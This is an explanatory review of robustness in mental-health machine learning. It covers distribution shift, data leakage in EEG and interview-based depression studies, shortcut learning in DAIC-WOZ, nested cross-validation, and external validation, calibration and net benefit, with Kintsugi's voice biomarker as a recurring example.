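# Robustness of machine learning models in mental health: new data, uncertainty, validation and adversarial training

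## What does robustness mean for a model that predicts mental illness?

Machine learning models in mental health learn from past cases to estimate things such as whether a new person has depression, how severe it is, whether a drug is likely to help, or whether the person may attempt suicide. Researchers build and test these models on data they already hold. Clinics then use them on other people, who may speak with a different accent, be scanned on a different machine, or have a much lower rate of illness than the research volunteers. Robustness is how well a model keeps its accuracy and its calibration (whether outcomes given a 30% probability occur about 30% of the time) when the data differ from its training data by chance, circumstance or intent.

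### One model, from recording to clinic

Kintsugi, a Californian company, built a model that scored depression from the sound of a person's voice. *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool* (Mazur, Costantino and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model was trained and tested. Three of the five researchers worked for the company. They advertised on Reddit, Craigslist, Facebook and Instagram, and 85,530 people enrolled. Most failed the eligibility checks or sent unusable audio, which left 14,898. Each was paid five dollars to fill in the PHQ-9, a nine-question form about depressive symptoms, and to speak into their own device for at least 25 seconds in answer to the prompt "How was your day?"

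The team trained the model on recordings from 10,442 of these people, each paired with the speaker's questionnaire score. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the known answers. The team then tested the model on the other 4,456 people. For each recording, the model returns a number between 0 and 1. Above 0.5631 the output is "signs of depression detected", below 0.4449 it is "not detected", and in between it is a recommendation that a clinician look further. About a fifth of the test group, 920 people, fell in that middle range. Among the rest, the model flagged 71.3% of those who had scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9 and gave "not detected" for 73.5% of those who had scored less.

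Kintsugi's *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, a set of slides for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes software that runs in the background of a telehealth call and gives the clinician a cue in real time. The input would be a patient in conversation, whereas the training data came from volunteers talking alone to a device. The slides also call the product language-agnostic. The documentation of a successor, Kintsugi's *Depression–Anxiety Model (DAM)*, which the company trained on about 35,000 speakers, makes much narrower claims. It limits the model to recordings of one person speaking English and warns that it may perform worse with noise or outside controlled recording environments.

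Kintsugi has closed its commercial operations and released its core work as open source, so nobody will find out how the original would have done at scale. *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (Innolitics, February 2026), a consultancy's account, adds that the company never filed its application for FDA clearance, although the slides mention one.

### Inputs and labels

Besides speech, models can take brain scans, EEG (the brain's electrical activity, recorded by electrodes on the scalp), social-media posts, clinical notes, phone and wearable sensor data, or health records. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Mental Health Disorders* (El-Sappagh, Nazih and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 papers, lists datasets of very different sizes, including EEG data on schizophrenia from 28 people and brain scans on autism from 1,112. Collections of social-media posts can be far larger.

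The label is the answer the model has to reproduce. It may be a clinician's diagnosis, a later event such as a readmission or a suicide attempt, or, very often in speech research, a questionnaire score. The PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire, asks how often each of eight symptoms occurred over the past two weeks, from 0 for "not at all" to 3 for "nearly every day". Totals run from 0 to 24, and *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) gives 10 as the standard screening threshold. The PHQ-9 adds a question on suicidal or self-injurious thoughts, which raises the maximum to 27.

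These labels are uncertain because psychiatry has no test for depression comparable to checking a suspected tumour under a microscope. Cearns, Hahn and Baune (2019), in *Recommendations and future directions for supervised machine learning in psychiatry*, list the difficulties: patients often have several conditions at once, no biomarker separates one disorder from another, symptom measures are imprecise, and people with the same diagnosis differ in their symptoms, the course of their illness and their response to drugs. On the PHQ-8, for example, two people can both score 12 without sharing a symptom, if one reports only four of the eight symptoms, each nearly every day, and the other reports only the other four, just as often.

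Raters disagree as well. In its clinical trial, Kintsugi compared its model with the SCID-5, a structured diagnostic interview. The company's slides give the SCID-5 a kappa of 0.28, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kintsugi argued that, at the lower bound of this estimate, even a perfect model would show only about 75% sensitivity and specificity. The company had an obvious interest in this argument, but noise in the label does limit the score that any model can get against it. Questionnaires add noise too. Mazur and colleagues put the PHQ-9's sensitivity and specificity at 88% each, so a model that reproduced it perfectly would still miss about one depressed person in eight.

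### How researchers score a model

Researchers ideally split their data into three sets. They fit the model on the training data, use the validation data to choose its settings, such as the cut-off above which a score counts as positive, and set the test data aside until the end. Cearns and colleagues suggest that a team with data from 500 people might use 300 for training and validation and keep 200 for the final test. If information about the test cases reaches the model before then (data leakage), the test score will be too high.

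Researchers use the word "validation" loosely. The Kintsugi team called its evaluation set a "validation" set and had no separate third set, so if it chose the two cut-offs on those same 4,456 people, its results slightly overstate the model's performance. Karlin, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System*, used a cleaner design. They took 2,007 real calls between members of a health plan and their case managers, masked the part of each call in which the manager read out the PHQ-9, and gave the developer the PHQ-8 scores for 1,336 of the calls. They held back the scores for the other 671 until the developer had submitted its predictions. The average error on those blind calls was about 4 points on the 24-point scale. This was still internal validation, because the blind calls were split off at random from the same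 health plan's calls. External validation would need people from another study, site, period or population.

The basic measures are easiest to see in actual counts. E-DAIC is a set of interviews with 275 American adults, whom its makers recruited, according to *SIGMA* (2026), from the general population and from veterans. An animated virtual interviewer called Ellie asked the questions. Ishikawa and Duke (2026), in *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks*, gave the transcripts to a general-purpose language model and had it estimate the probability that each person was depressed:

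| | Model: depressed | Model: not depressed |
|---|---|---|
| Label: depressed (86 people) | 58 | 28 |
| Label: not depressed (189 people) | 51 | 138 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model correctly identifies, here 58 of 86, or 67%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly rules out, here 138 of 189, or 73%. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two, 70%, and guessing scores 50%. Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 71%. This is only slightly better than the 69% one would get by labelling everyone as not depressed, since most of the participants are not. Another of Ishikawa and Duke's models, trained on the participants' words alone, had a plain accuracy of 67%, which is below that baseline. Its balanced accuracy of 62% was still better than guessing, which shows that it had learned something.

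The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a model ranks a random case above a random non-case, so it doesn't depend on a cut-off. An AUC of 0.50 is chance. The language model's AUC was 0.825. When Ishikawa and Duke combined its output with the participants' words, the AUC fell to 0.768 but balanced accuracy rose to 72%, so the two measures can rank models differently.

A model is well calibrated if, among the people to whom it assigns a 30% risk, about 30 in 100 turn out to have the condition. Statisticians summarise calibration with a slope and an intercept. The AUC does not measure calibration, since halving every probability leaves the ranking unchanged. The language model may well have been poorly calibrated, because its best cut-off was about 0.15, which suggests that its probabilities were too low.

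### Three ways the data can change

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. We write *x* for the input and *y* for the label.

In covariate shift, P(*x*) changes but the right answer for a given input stays the same. This can make predictions worse because a model approximates the right answer well only for inputs similar to those it saw often in training. E-DAIC has a covariate shift between its training and test sets. A human operator controlled Ellie in some interviews and software controlled her in others, and *SIGMA* points out that the training set includes both kinds while the test set has only the automated kind. Changes in microphones, rooms and interviewers can also cause covariate shift, and *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) notes that research on detecting depression from speech has paid them comparatively little attention.

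In prevalence shift, P(*y*) changes: the condition is more or less common than it was in the training data, while cases and non-cases each look the same as before. Take a model with sensitivity and specificity of 0.80 and screen 1,000 people, half of them depressed. It flags 400 of the 500 depressed people and, wrongly, 100 of the 500 others, so 80% of its positive results are correct. Now screen 1,000 people of whom 5% are depressed. It flags 40 of the 50 and 190 of the 950, and only 40 of 230 positives, about 17%, are correct. In general, with prevalence *p*,

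share of positives that are correct = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

The Kintsugi study shows how large this gap can be. Just over 45% of its sample scored above the PHQ-9 threshold, whereas Mazur and colleagues give 8.6% as the prevalence of major depressive episodes in the United States. In their sample, 69.3% of the voice model's positive results were correct, but at a prevalence of 8.6% only about 20% would be. Its negative results would become more reliable, going from 75% correct to about 96%. The comparison is rough, since a questionnaire score and a depressive episode are different things. The PHQ-9 itself, with 88% sensitivity and 88% specificity, would also have a low rate of correct positives at that prevalence, about 41%.

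Prevalence shift is also the easiest of the three to repair, if someone knows the new prevalence. The correction converts the model's probability to odds, multiplies them by the new odds of illness in the population and divides by the old ones. For example, an 80% probability at 50% prevalence is odds of 4 to 1. At 5% prevalence, the population odds are 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 1, so the corrected odds are 4 to 19, which is again a probability of 17%.

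In concept shift, P(*y*|*x*) changes because the relationship between input and label has changed, so the same recording now calls for a different answer. (Prevalence shift also changes P(*y*|*x*), as the example shows, but only through the base rate.) One cause is a new definition of the label. Ishikawa and Duke applied a model of Chinese interview text to 62 patients whose depression had been rated on the Hamilton scale, for which several cut-offs are in use. On the same interviews, the AUC was 0.564 with a depression threshold of 8 points, 0.442 with 17 and 0.422 with 24. With so few patients the exact figures mean little, and none is far from chance, but the choice of threshold determined whether the AUC was above or below chance. Kintsugi faced a similar change when its model, built on questionnaire scores, was judged against a diagnostic interview.

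A change in the mix of patients can have the same effect. Suppose that older people speak more slowly whether or not they are depressed. Slow speech is then stronger evidence of depression at 25 than at 75. A model that receives only the speech learns an average over the ages in its training data, and in a clinic for the elderly that average is wrong. Blaas, Goliński and colleagues (2024), in *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare*, work this out formally. With *v* for a characteristic such as age,

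P(*y*|*x*) = Σ P(*y*|*x*, *v*) × P(*v*|*x*), summed over the values of *v*.

P(*y*|*x*) can change when the make-up of the population changes, even if every P(*y*|*x*, *v*) stays fixed. In a deliberately harsh simulation, a high reading indicated illness in one group and a low reading indicated it in the other. A predictor trained on data in which the second group made up 40% of patients did worse than guessing once that share passed 80%. Adding group membership (*v*) to the inputs removed the loss in performance.

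Adding *v* helps if it is a real cause of the illness, but can make the model worse if the two merely occur together in the training data. It gains nothing if *v* can already be inferred from the input, as a speaker's sex largely may be from a voice. The only real data Blaas and colleagues used were heart recordings, so for psychiatry this is still theory, though the Kintsugi results fit it. In people aged 60 and over, specificity was 87% and sensitivity was 63%, while in younger people both were 72%.

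### Four strands of robustness

El-Sappagh and colleagues define robustness broadly, as an algorithm's ability to deal with execution failures, incorrect inputs or unknown data, and they sort the work on it into four strands. The first is performance, which covers the measures above. The second is estimating and reducing a model's uncertainty. Kintsugi's middle band is a simple version of this, but a limited one, because a recording unlike anything in the training data can still score far from both cut-offs. The third is validation, which concerns whom the developers tested the model on. The fourth is security and adversarial training. Someone could deliberately alter an input slightly to make the model get it wrong, and the proposed defence is to train the model on such inputs.

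They mainly object that most studies call a model robust when it is merely accurate. For example, one study in the review reports 98% accuracy at detecting schizophrenia from EEG on the 28-person dataset. In the review's table of twelve studies that combine several types of data, seven are listed with cross-validation (repeated splits of a single sample), five with no validation, and none with an external test. A high score on a model's original data may not carry over to new data. The Chinese text model that Ishikawa and Duke audited had an AUC of about 0.98 on the interviews it was developed on and 0.672 on another set of Chinese interviews.

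The review goes further and concludes, probably too strongly, that existing models are not robust, because their developers took no suitable security and privacy measures, did no external validation and used small datasets. The claim about external validation is wrong for the field as a whole, since Cearns and colleagues had already described a model of antidepressant response that its developers tested on a separate trial. The review's own chapter on mental disorders also has parts on combined data, fairness, explanation and datasets but none on robustness, so it gives little support for such an unqualified conclusion.

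## Why do reported accuracies come out too high?

The 98% accuracy for schizophrenia in El-Sappagh and colleagues' review came from a 28-person EEG dataset, probably a widely used public one with 14 patients and 14 healthy people from Warsaw. Racz and Csukly (2026), in *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*, trained three models on the Warsaw recordings. The models scored 86%, 97% and 98% with a common but faulty way of splitting the data, but only 58%, 65% and 73% with a correct split. Both tests used the same 28 people, so the higher scores were inflated by the faulty split, and distribution shift played no part in the drop.

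### The same people in training and test

An EEG recording lasts for minutes, and researchers usually cut it into segments of a few seconds to give the model more examples. Suppose that 40 people, half of them depressed, contribute 100 segments each. A random split might put 3,200 segments in the training set and 800 in the test set, with about 80 of each person's segments in training and 20 in the test. A model can then learn each person's pattern along with their diagnosis. It can label a test segment by finding the most similar training segments, which will mostly come from the same person, and repeating their label. It could get all 800 right without having learned anything about depression, and would then do no better than chance on a new person. Researchers can prevent this by splitting the data by person, with all the segments from 32 people in the training set and all the segments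 from the other 8 in the test set.

*Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* isolates the effect of recognizing individuals in a depression dataset. The researchers trained a classifier to tell the individuals apart, without giving it any diagnoses. They then looked up the diagnosis of whichever person it identified, which gave an AUC of 1.000. A model trained on diagnoses and tested on new people still had an AUC of 0.959, so the data probably also contain a real difference between the diagnostic groups.

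Accuracy often falls sharply when a model is tested on people who weren't in its training data. Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, trained a published neural network to distinguish 49 people with Alzheimer's disease from 49 who had memory complaints but no measurable impairment. It was 99.8% accurate when they split two-second EEG segments at random, so that the same person could appear in both the training and test sets. When they split by person, accuracy fell to 53.0% (95% interval 43% to 65%), which is no better than chance. The patients were on average ten years older than the comparison group, which if anything should have made the task easier. In a second experiment, on detecting epileptic seizures within a recording, accuracy fell less, from 79.1% to 65.1%. Each person in that experiment supplied segments with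 and without a seizure, so recognising the person wasn't enough to classify a segment.

The drop is about as bad for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning* (Aggul, 2026) used recordings from 121 children, about half of them with ADHD, and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Balanced accuracy was 95.6% when the model was tested on random segments and 61.0% when it was tested on new children. Newer models have the same problem. One of Racz and Csukly's three models was built on a foundation model, a large network already trained on a huge collection of EEGs. Its accuracy fell from 89% to 59% on data from 77 people in Budapest.

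Brookshire and colleagues examined 63 deep-learning papers on EEG and found that only 17 clearly avoided putting data from the same person in both the training and test sets. Of the nine papers on depression, three avoided this fault, four did not, and two were unclear. The count may slightly overstate the problem, because papers that cut recordings into segments and did not mention keeping each person's segments together were counted as faulty. Racz and Csukly reviewed 95 papers on schizophrenia and also looked for a second fault, choosing features before splitting the data. The median of the best accuracies was 97% in papers where they found either fault and 86% where they found neither. These groups of papers differ in other ways too, so a fairer comparison comes from the six papers that tried both ways of splitting the same data. Their accuracies averaged 99% when the same people appeared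 in both sets and 88% when they did not.

### Preparing the data too early

Test cases can also influence a model during data preparation. Suppose researchers have 5,000 EEG measurements on each of 100 people, and none of the measurements is related to the illness. About 250 will still differ by chance between patients and healthy people at the 5% significance level. If the researchers select those 250 using all 100 people and then split the sample into training and test sets, the chance differences will also appear in the test set, because the test cases helped produce them.

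Cearns and colleagues simulated a dataset of 500 people and 3,000 features, only 10 of which were related to the outcome. Selecting features on the whole dataset gave an AUC of 0.999, while repeating the selection inside each training portion gave 0.502. The effect is usually smaller with real data. *Inflated prediction accuracy of neuropsychiatric biomarkers caused by data leakage* (Shim, Lee and Hwang, 2021) compared 58 people with post-traumatic stress disorder and 58 healthy people on 5,940 measures of how their EEG channels vary together. Accuracy averaged 77% or 80%, depending on the classifier, when features were selected on the whole dataset, and 68% when they were selected using only the training data.

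Data leakage inflates results more when the true signal is weak. In *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) predicted age, attention problems and one other measure from functional brain scans of several hundred young people, then measured the correlation between predicted and true values. Selecting features before setting aside the test data raised the correlation from 0.80 to 0.83 for age, which brain scans predict well. For attention problems, which the scans did not predict, it raised the correlation from 0.01 to 0.48. This is a problem for psychiatry, where the true signal is often weak. The inflation was smallest in the study's largest dataset, which included nearly 8,000 children.

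Rosenblatt and colleagues also found leaks that did little harm. Putting members of the same family in both the training and test sets changed the correlations by at most 0.02 in the full datasets. Removing the influence of nuisance variables from the whole sample before splitting it lowered the scores. These are still mistakes, but a leak doesn't necessarily mean that a study's result is inflated.

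Choosing predictors using the whole sample, before setting test data aside, has also distorted summaries of the literature. *Data leakage in machine learning studies creep into meta-analytic estimates* (van de Mortel and van Wingen, 2025) rechecked a meta-analysis of studies predicting treatment response in depression. Researchers appeared to have chosen predictors this way in 20 of the brain-scan studies (45%) and 5 of the clinical-data studies (38%). The meta-analysis had pooled results as a diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive prediction among patients with the outcome divided by the odds among those without it. Excluding the suspect studies lowered this ratio from about 12.6 to 7.5 for brain scans and from 5.1 to 3.7 for clinical data. If sensitivity and specificity are assumed equal, the change for brain scans corresponds to both falling from about 78% to about 73%.

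Oversampling causes a similar problem. When few people in a sample are ill, researchers often add artificial cases to even out the numbers. SMOTE, a widely used method, creates each new case somewhere on the line between two real cases that are close together. If this happens before the split, an artificial case in one set may lie between real cases in the other. In an example from outside psychiatry, *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data* (2020) reports an AUC of 0.95 with SMOTE before the split and 0.48 with SMOTE after it. The paper also reproduces eleven published studies and gets close to their reported results only by oversampling before the split. *Risk of data leakage in estimating the diagnostic performance* describes the same kind of inflation when researchers artificially enlarge EEG datasets for psychiatric diagnosis.

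This mistake still occurs. *Machine learning algorithms to predict depression in older adults in China* (2025) describes applying SMOTE and "thereafter" dividing the data into training and test sets. Its best AUC was a modest 0.738, and even that may be too high.

### Tuning, and nested cross-validation

Most models have settings that researchers must choose, such as the number of layers in a network. Suppose a team tries 20 settings, each producing a model that would be right for 60% of new patients, and tests all 20 models on the same 100 people. The scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. If they vary independently, the highest score will be about 69% on average. In practice the models make many of the same errors, so the highest score tends to be closer to 60%, but reporting it still overstates the chosen model's accuracy on new patients.

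A team with plenty of data can avoid this by keeping a separate test set. With less data, the standard remedy is nested cross-validation. Ordinary tenfold cross-validation cuts the sample into ten parts, trains on nine, tests on the tenth, and rotates until every part has served as the test. The nested version puts a second rotation inside the first. With 200 people, it works as follows:

1. Set 20 people aside as the outer test group.
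2. Divide the other 180 into ten inner groups of 18. For each candidate setting, train on 162 people and score on the remaining 18, ten times over, and average the ten scores.
3. Take the setting with the best average, retrain on all 180, and score the result once on the 20.
4. Do the same with the next 20 people, until everyone has been in an outer test group, and average the ten outer scores.

Filling in missing values, selecting features, oversampling and any other step that learns from the data must be done afresh within each training portion. Cearns and colleagues recommend software "pipelines", which chain these steps to the model so that they always use the same training cases. If there are several segments per person, all of a person's segments must stay in the same group. The ten rounds may produce different settings, so the final accuracy describes the procedure rather than any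 one model.

Even with nesting, reported accuracies can be too high. Cearns and colleagues warn that the training groups overlap heavily and that some optimism may remain in small samples, where they suggest little or no tuning. A team can also run the whole nested procedure with a dozen kinds of model and publish the best one, which brings back the original problem. Something similar can happen between teams. Of the 95 schizophrenia papers, 43 used the 28 people from Warsaw, so many researchers could choose their methods knowing what had already worked on those people.

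Studies that use social media to detect mental illness often don't tune all their models or report their settings. *Machine Learning Approaches for Mental Illness Detection on Social Media* (Cao, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 47 studies, mostly about depression and mostly using Twitter. Only 13 (27.7%) reported their settings and tuned all their models. Another 4 tuned some of them, 11 reported settings without tuning, and 19 did neither. Eight studies (17.0%) did not divide their data adequately or did not explain how they divided it.

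A reported accuracy means little without a proper split, but a model left at its default settings is more likely to score too low than too high. Default settings bias comparisons when only some models are tuned, as in one of the 47 studies, which tuned its preferred type of model and left its rivals at their defaults. The 17% is also probably too low as a rate of leakage, because the reviewers checked whether a study had separate sets but not whether posts by one user could end up in both.

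### Small test sets and selective reporting

Even without any leak, a score from a small test is partly luck. If a model is right for a share *p* of all patients, its accuracy on *n* randomly chosen test cases has a standard deviation of

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For a model that is right 61% of the time, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 11 percentage points with 20 test cases, 5 with 100 and 1.5 with 1,000.

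Flint, Cearns and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression*, used 61% because their own model reached that accuracy. They had brain scans from 1,868 people, half of them with depression. Their model was a support-vector machine, a standard method that looks for the best boundary between two groups. In an earlier competition on scans from the same source, 49 teams had reached accuracies of 60% to 65%. Many smaller studies had reported 80% or more.

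To find out why, they imitated the small studies by drawing 1,000 random samples of each size from 4 to 150 people. For each sample, they trained a model on all but one person and tested it on that person, repeating this for everyone in the sample. Accuracy ranged from 10% to 95% with 20 people and from 35% to 81% with 100.

They then tested the effects of small training sets and small test sets separately. When they trained on small samples but always tested on 300 people, no model exceeded about 70% accuracy. When they kept one well-trained model and varied only the test set, accuracy on 20 people again ranged from 35% to 95%, and it was at least 70% in 30% of draws. So the very high scores come from small test sets, not small training sets. A dummy classifier that ignored the scans and guessed showed the same pattern, so the brains and the choice of patients can't explain it.

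This error goes in both directions, so by itself it would not make the published average too high, but selective publication would. If 100 teams each tested a model with a true accuracy of 61% on 20 people, the binomial distribution implies that about 28 of them would see 70% or more. If only those 28 published, the published average would be about 74%, even though every team had calculated its accuracy correctly. Flint and colleagues did not measure how many weak results go unpublished, but an earlier analysis that they cite fits this explanation. In studies of schizophrenia, depression and ADHD, balanced accuracy was lower in larger samples, with correlations from −0.32 to −0.43. Another possible reason is that small studies recruit more uniform patients, who really are easier to classify.

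Cutting recordings into segments doesn't add people to the test. Aggul's 15,014 segments came from only 121 children. When tested on new children, the best network had a balanced accuracy of 73%, and the 95% interval still ran from 66% to 80%.

### Shortcuts in the data

A model may also rely on a cue that goes with the label in one dataset but has little to do with the illness. Brookshire and colleagues describe a data-mining competition in which patients' ID numbers helped to predict breast cancer, possibly because the organisers had merged records from different institutions. In one social media study reviewed by Cao and colleagues, researchers identified depressed users by searching for tweets containing the phrase "I was diagnosed with depression". Unless the researchers remove those tweets, a model can identify these users from the phrase alone.

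The best-documented case in depression research is DAIC-WOZ, a set of 189 interviews that E-DAIC later extended. A human operator chose what Ellie, the virtual interviewer, said from a stock of 191 lines. In *DAIC-WOZ*, Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024) trained some models on only the participants' words and others on only Ellie's lines. They measured performance by F1, which is twice the number of correctly identified cases divided by the sum of that doubled number, the false alarms and the misses, and averaged the F1 scores for the depressed and non-depressed groups. Longformer, a language model for long texts, scored 0.72 on the participants' words and 0.84 on Ellie's. A network linking words to the interviews they occur in scored 0.85 and 0.88. When the researchers counted people as depressed only if both versions of this network agreed, the score was 0.90, at that time the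 highest for any model using only text from these interviews.

Ellie's lines indicate who has depression because the operator reacted to what people said. When a participant mentioned a past diagnosis of depression, Ellie asked follow-up questions, such as whether they still went to therapy, and the models learned to recognize them. Most of these questions come later in the interview. Longformer scored 0.84 on Ellie's lines from the second half alone and 0.60 on those from the first half. Such a model finds people who have already told someone about their depression. It would be of little use for finding undiagnosed people, or with an interviewer who asks everyone the same questions.

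The test set had only 35 interviews, though. The published scores imply that Longformer made nine errors on the participants' words and five on Ellie's, while the second model made five and four, a difference of one person.

A follow-up, *When Consistency Becomes Bias* (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026), found the same problem in another dataset but weaker evidence of it in DAIC-WOZ. In 116 Italian interviews, Longformer scored 0.98 on the interviewers' words and 0.79 on the participants', so the problem is not limited to Ellie. But on the 47 DAIC-WOZ interviews that the first study had not used, Longformer did worse with Ellie's lines (0.53) than with the participants' (0.68), and the second model did only slightly better with Ellie's (0.62 against 0.59). It is well established that the shortcut exists, but it is still unclear how much it raises scores on DAIC-WOZ.

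The new test also shows the effect of tuning, because the researchers had picked the version of each model that did best on the 35 interviews. The second model scored 0.85 and 0.88 on those interviews, but only 0.59 and 0.62 on the other 47. Part of the drop may be due to luck, since the samples are small. Much of the published work on DAIC-WOZ reports scores on the same 35 interviews.

### What a sound internal test can show

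If a team puts each person's recordings in either the training data or the test data, does all its preparation using only the training data, and tests on enough people, its score is a fair estimate of how the model would do on similar people recruited in the same way and recorded with the same equipment. This score can still be high. *Subject-Wise Depression Screening from Eight-Channel Resting-State EEG* reports 93.5% balanced accuracy on people the model had not seen. *Deep learning using electroencephalogram (EEG) data for diagnosing and predicting SSRI response* pooled recordings of 203 depressed and 146 healthy people from several datasets, and its model classified only 67.5% of unseen people correctly.

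A high test score does not show whether a model has detected the illness or another difference between the two groups in that sample, such as medication or the way an interviewer talks to patients. Such a shortcut is present in both the training and test data, so splitting the data correctly does not expose it. Researchers have to look for it, for example by training separate models on the interviewer's speech and the patient's.

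Even when accuracy is measured correctly on one dataset, it doesn't reliably predict accuracy on another. With correct splits, Racz and Csukly's foundation model was 83% accurate on adolescents from Moscow and 59% on adults from Budapest, even though they had trained its final classifier separately for each group. Training the whole model on one group and testing it on the other would be a harder test, and none of the 95 schizophrenia papers they reviewed reported a test of this kind.

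## How are models tested on new patients, and how often?

In external validation, researchers test a trained model on people outside the original sample, without retraining it. A model can do well in one such test and badly in another because new patients can differ from the original ones in many ways.

### Later patients, other places, other clinics

*Externally validated clinical prediction models for estimating treatment outcomes* (Burghoorn, Booij and colleagues, 2024) classifies external tests by what has changed: the time, the place or the treatment setting.

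In temporal validation, a team might build a model on patients a hospital treated up to 2019 and test it on those it treated in 2021. The hospital and its catchment area stay the same, so the test mainly detects changes over time, such as new treatments or new ways of recording a diagnosis.

Geographical validation tests a model on patients from a different place, which can reveal that the model depends on local habits. For example, if doctors at one hospital give a questionnaire only to patients they are already worried about, having a score on file predicts relapse at that hospital but perhaps not elsewhere.

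A change of setting, such as from a psychiatric hospital to a family doctor's practice, usually means milder illness and lower prevalence. Researchers can also change the population, for example by training a model on adults and testing it on adolescents. In practice, tests often change several of these things at once, which makes a failure hard to explain.

Leave-one-site-out testing tests a model several times using one dataset. With five hospitals, researchers train the model on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat this until each hospital has been the test site. The spread of the five scores matters as much as their average. An average AUC of 0.70 could come from five hospitals that are all close to 0.70, or from four at 0.77 and one at 0.42. Researchers have also used this method on trials of antipsychotic drugs, leaving out one trial at a time instead of one hospital.

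This is a weaker test than a fully external one because hospitals in a joint study usually follow a common protocol, and the team can see all five scores while it is still choosing its methods. Reviewers don't always count it as external validation. Burghoorn and colleagues did, but they missed a study of lithium response because its abstract mentioned only cross-validation.

In prospective testing, the team fixes the model and records its predictions for patients as they arrive, before anyone knows the outcomes. This rules out tuning to known answers and shows whether the model's inputs are available when a clinician needs the prediction. Karlin and colleagues' blind test on health-plan calls also ruled out such tuning, but it could not show whether the inputs would be available in time, because the calls had already been recorded.

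Accuracy becomes harder to judge once clinicians act on the predictions. If a correct warning leads to treatment that prevents a relapse, the warning looks like a false alarm. A better test is then a randomised trial that compares outcomes between patients whose clinicians use the model and patients whose clinicians do not. Meehan, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical prediction models in psychiatry*, found virtually no published evaluations of whether using a model improved patients' outcomes. The closest were two studies that tried a psychosis risk calculator in practice and gave early evidence that it was technically feasible and that clinicians would cooperate with its use.

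### Discrimination and calibration on new patients

Discrimination is how well a model separates people who have the outcome from people who don't, and researchers usually measure it by the AUC. The AUC can fall in a new sample even if every predicted risk is correct. Suppose that at one clinic half the patients have a 10% risk of relapse and half have a 50% risk, and the model gives each patient the right figure. The AUC is 0.74. At a second clinic, half have a 20% risk and half have a 40% risk, and the model is again right for every patient. The average risk is 30% at both clinics, but the AUC at the second is only 0.62 because the patients' risks are closer together. Researchers can check for this by comparing the mix of patients in the two samples. Meehan and colleagues found only two external validations that reported such a comparison.

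Calibration on new patients is usually summarised by fitting a line:

log odds of the actual risk = intercept + slope × log odds of the predicted risk.

With perfect calibration, the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1. If the slope is 1 but the intercept is negative, the predictions are too high throughout, as happens when a model moves to a clinic where the illness is rarer. Statisticians often report the intercept with the slope held at 1, which shows whether the predictions are too high or too low on average.

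A calibration slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. With a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 0, the actual log odds are half the predicted log odds, so the actual odds are the square root of the predicted odds. A prediction of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, then corresponds to actual odds of 3 to 1, or 75%.

| Predicted risk | Actual risk |
|---|---|
| 10% | 25% |
| 20% | 33% |
| 50% | 50% |
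| 80% | 67% |
| 90% | 75% |

A clinician who reassures a patient because of a 10% prediction is badly misled here. The AUC would not reveal the problem, nor would the average prediction if as many patients had predictions near 90% as near 10%. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, note that slopes are below 1 in many external tests because the original model was overfitted. An overfitted model has learned some chance patterns along with the real ones, so it exaggerates the differences between people.

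### Is the model worth using?

A model can have a respectable AUC and good calibration and still be of no help in deciding whom to treat. Net benefit measures its usefulness by crediting the model for each true positive and charging it for each false positive:

net benefit = true positives / *n* − (false positives / *n*) × *t* / (1 − *t*).

Here *n* is the number of people and *t* is the lowest risk at which a clinician would act. A clinician who would act at a 10% risk accepts nine false alarms for every true case, so each false alarm counts against the model one ninth as much as a true positive counts in its favor.

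In the earlier example of screening 1,000 people, 50 of them depressed, the model correctly flagged 40 and wrongly flagged 190. With *t* at 10%, its net benefit is 0.040 − 0.190/9, or about 0.019, which is as good as finding 19 depressed people with no false alarms. Flagging nobody scores 0 and flagging everybody scores −0.056, so the model is worth using. If false alarms are more harmful and *t* is 20%, the net benefit is 0.040 − 0.190/4, or about −0.008, and the clinic would be better off without the model.

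A decision curve shows a model's net benefit over a range of values of *t*, alongside the net benefit of treating everyone and of treating no one. Of the 308 models that Meehan and colleagues reviewed, only two, both for psychosis risk, had been assessed this way.

### How many patients a test needs

The precision of an external test depends heavily on the number of events, meaning people who turn out to have the outcome. Riley and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts whether hospital patients with covid-19 will deteriorate. They simulated 100 external tests, each with 100 patients and about 43 events, and generated the outcomes so that the model was perfectly calibrated. The estimated actual risk still varied widely between tests, from about 0 to 30% for patients with a predicted risk below 5%, and from about 60% to 100% for those with a predicted risk of 90%.

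A common rule of thumb asks for at least 100 events and 100 non-events, or 200 of each for a calibration curve. Riley and colleagues recommend a separate calculation for each model, because the answer also depends on how widely its predictions are spread. For the covid-19 model, which had an expected AUC of 0.77, they get these minimums:

| Aim | Events | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| AUC to within 0.05 either way | 149 | 347 |
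| Calibration slope to within 0.15 either way | 408 | 949 |
| Calibration slope to within 0.10 either way | 918 | 2,137 |

A test with enough patients to estimate the AUC can therefore have far too few to assess calibration. The numbers would be different for a psychiatric model, but rare outcomes always require large samples. If 1% of patients attempt suicide during follow-up, a study needs about 10,000 patients to observe 100 attempts.

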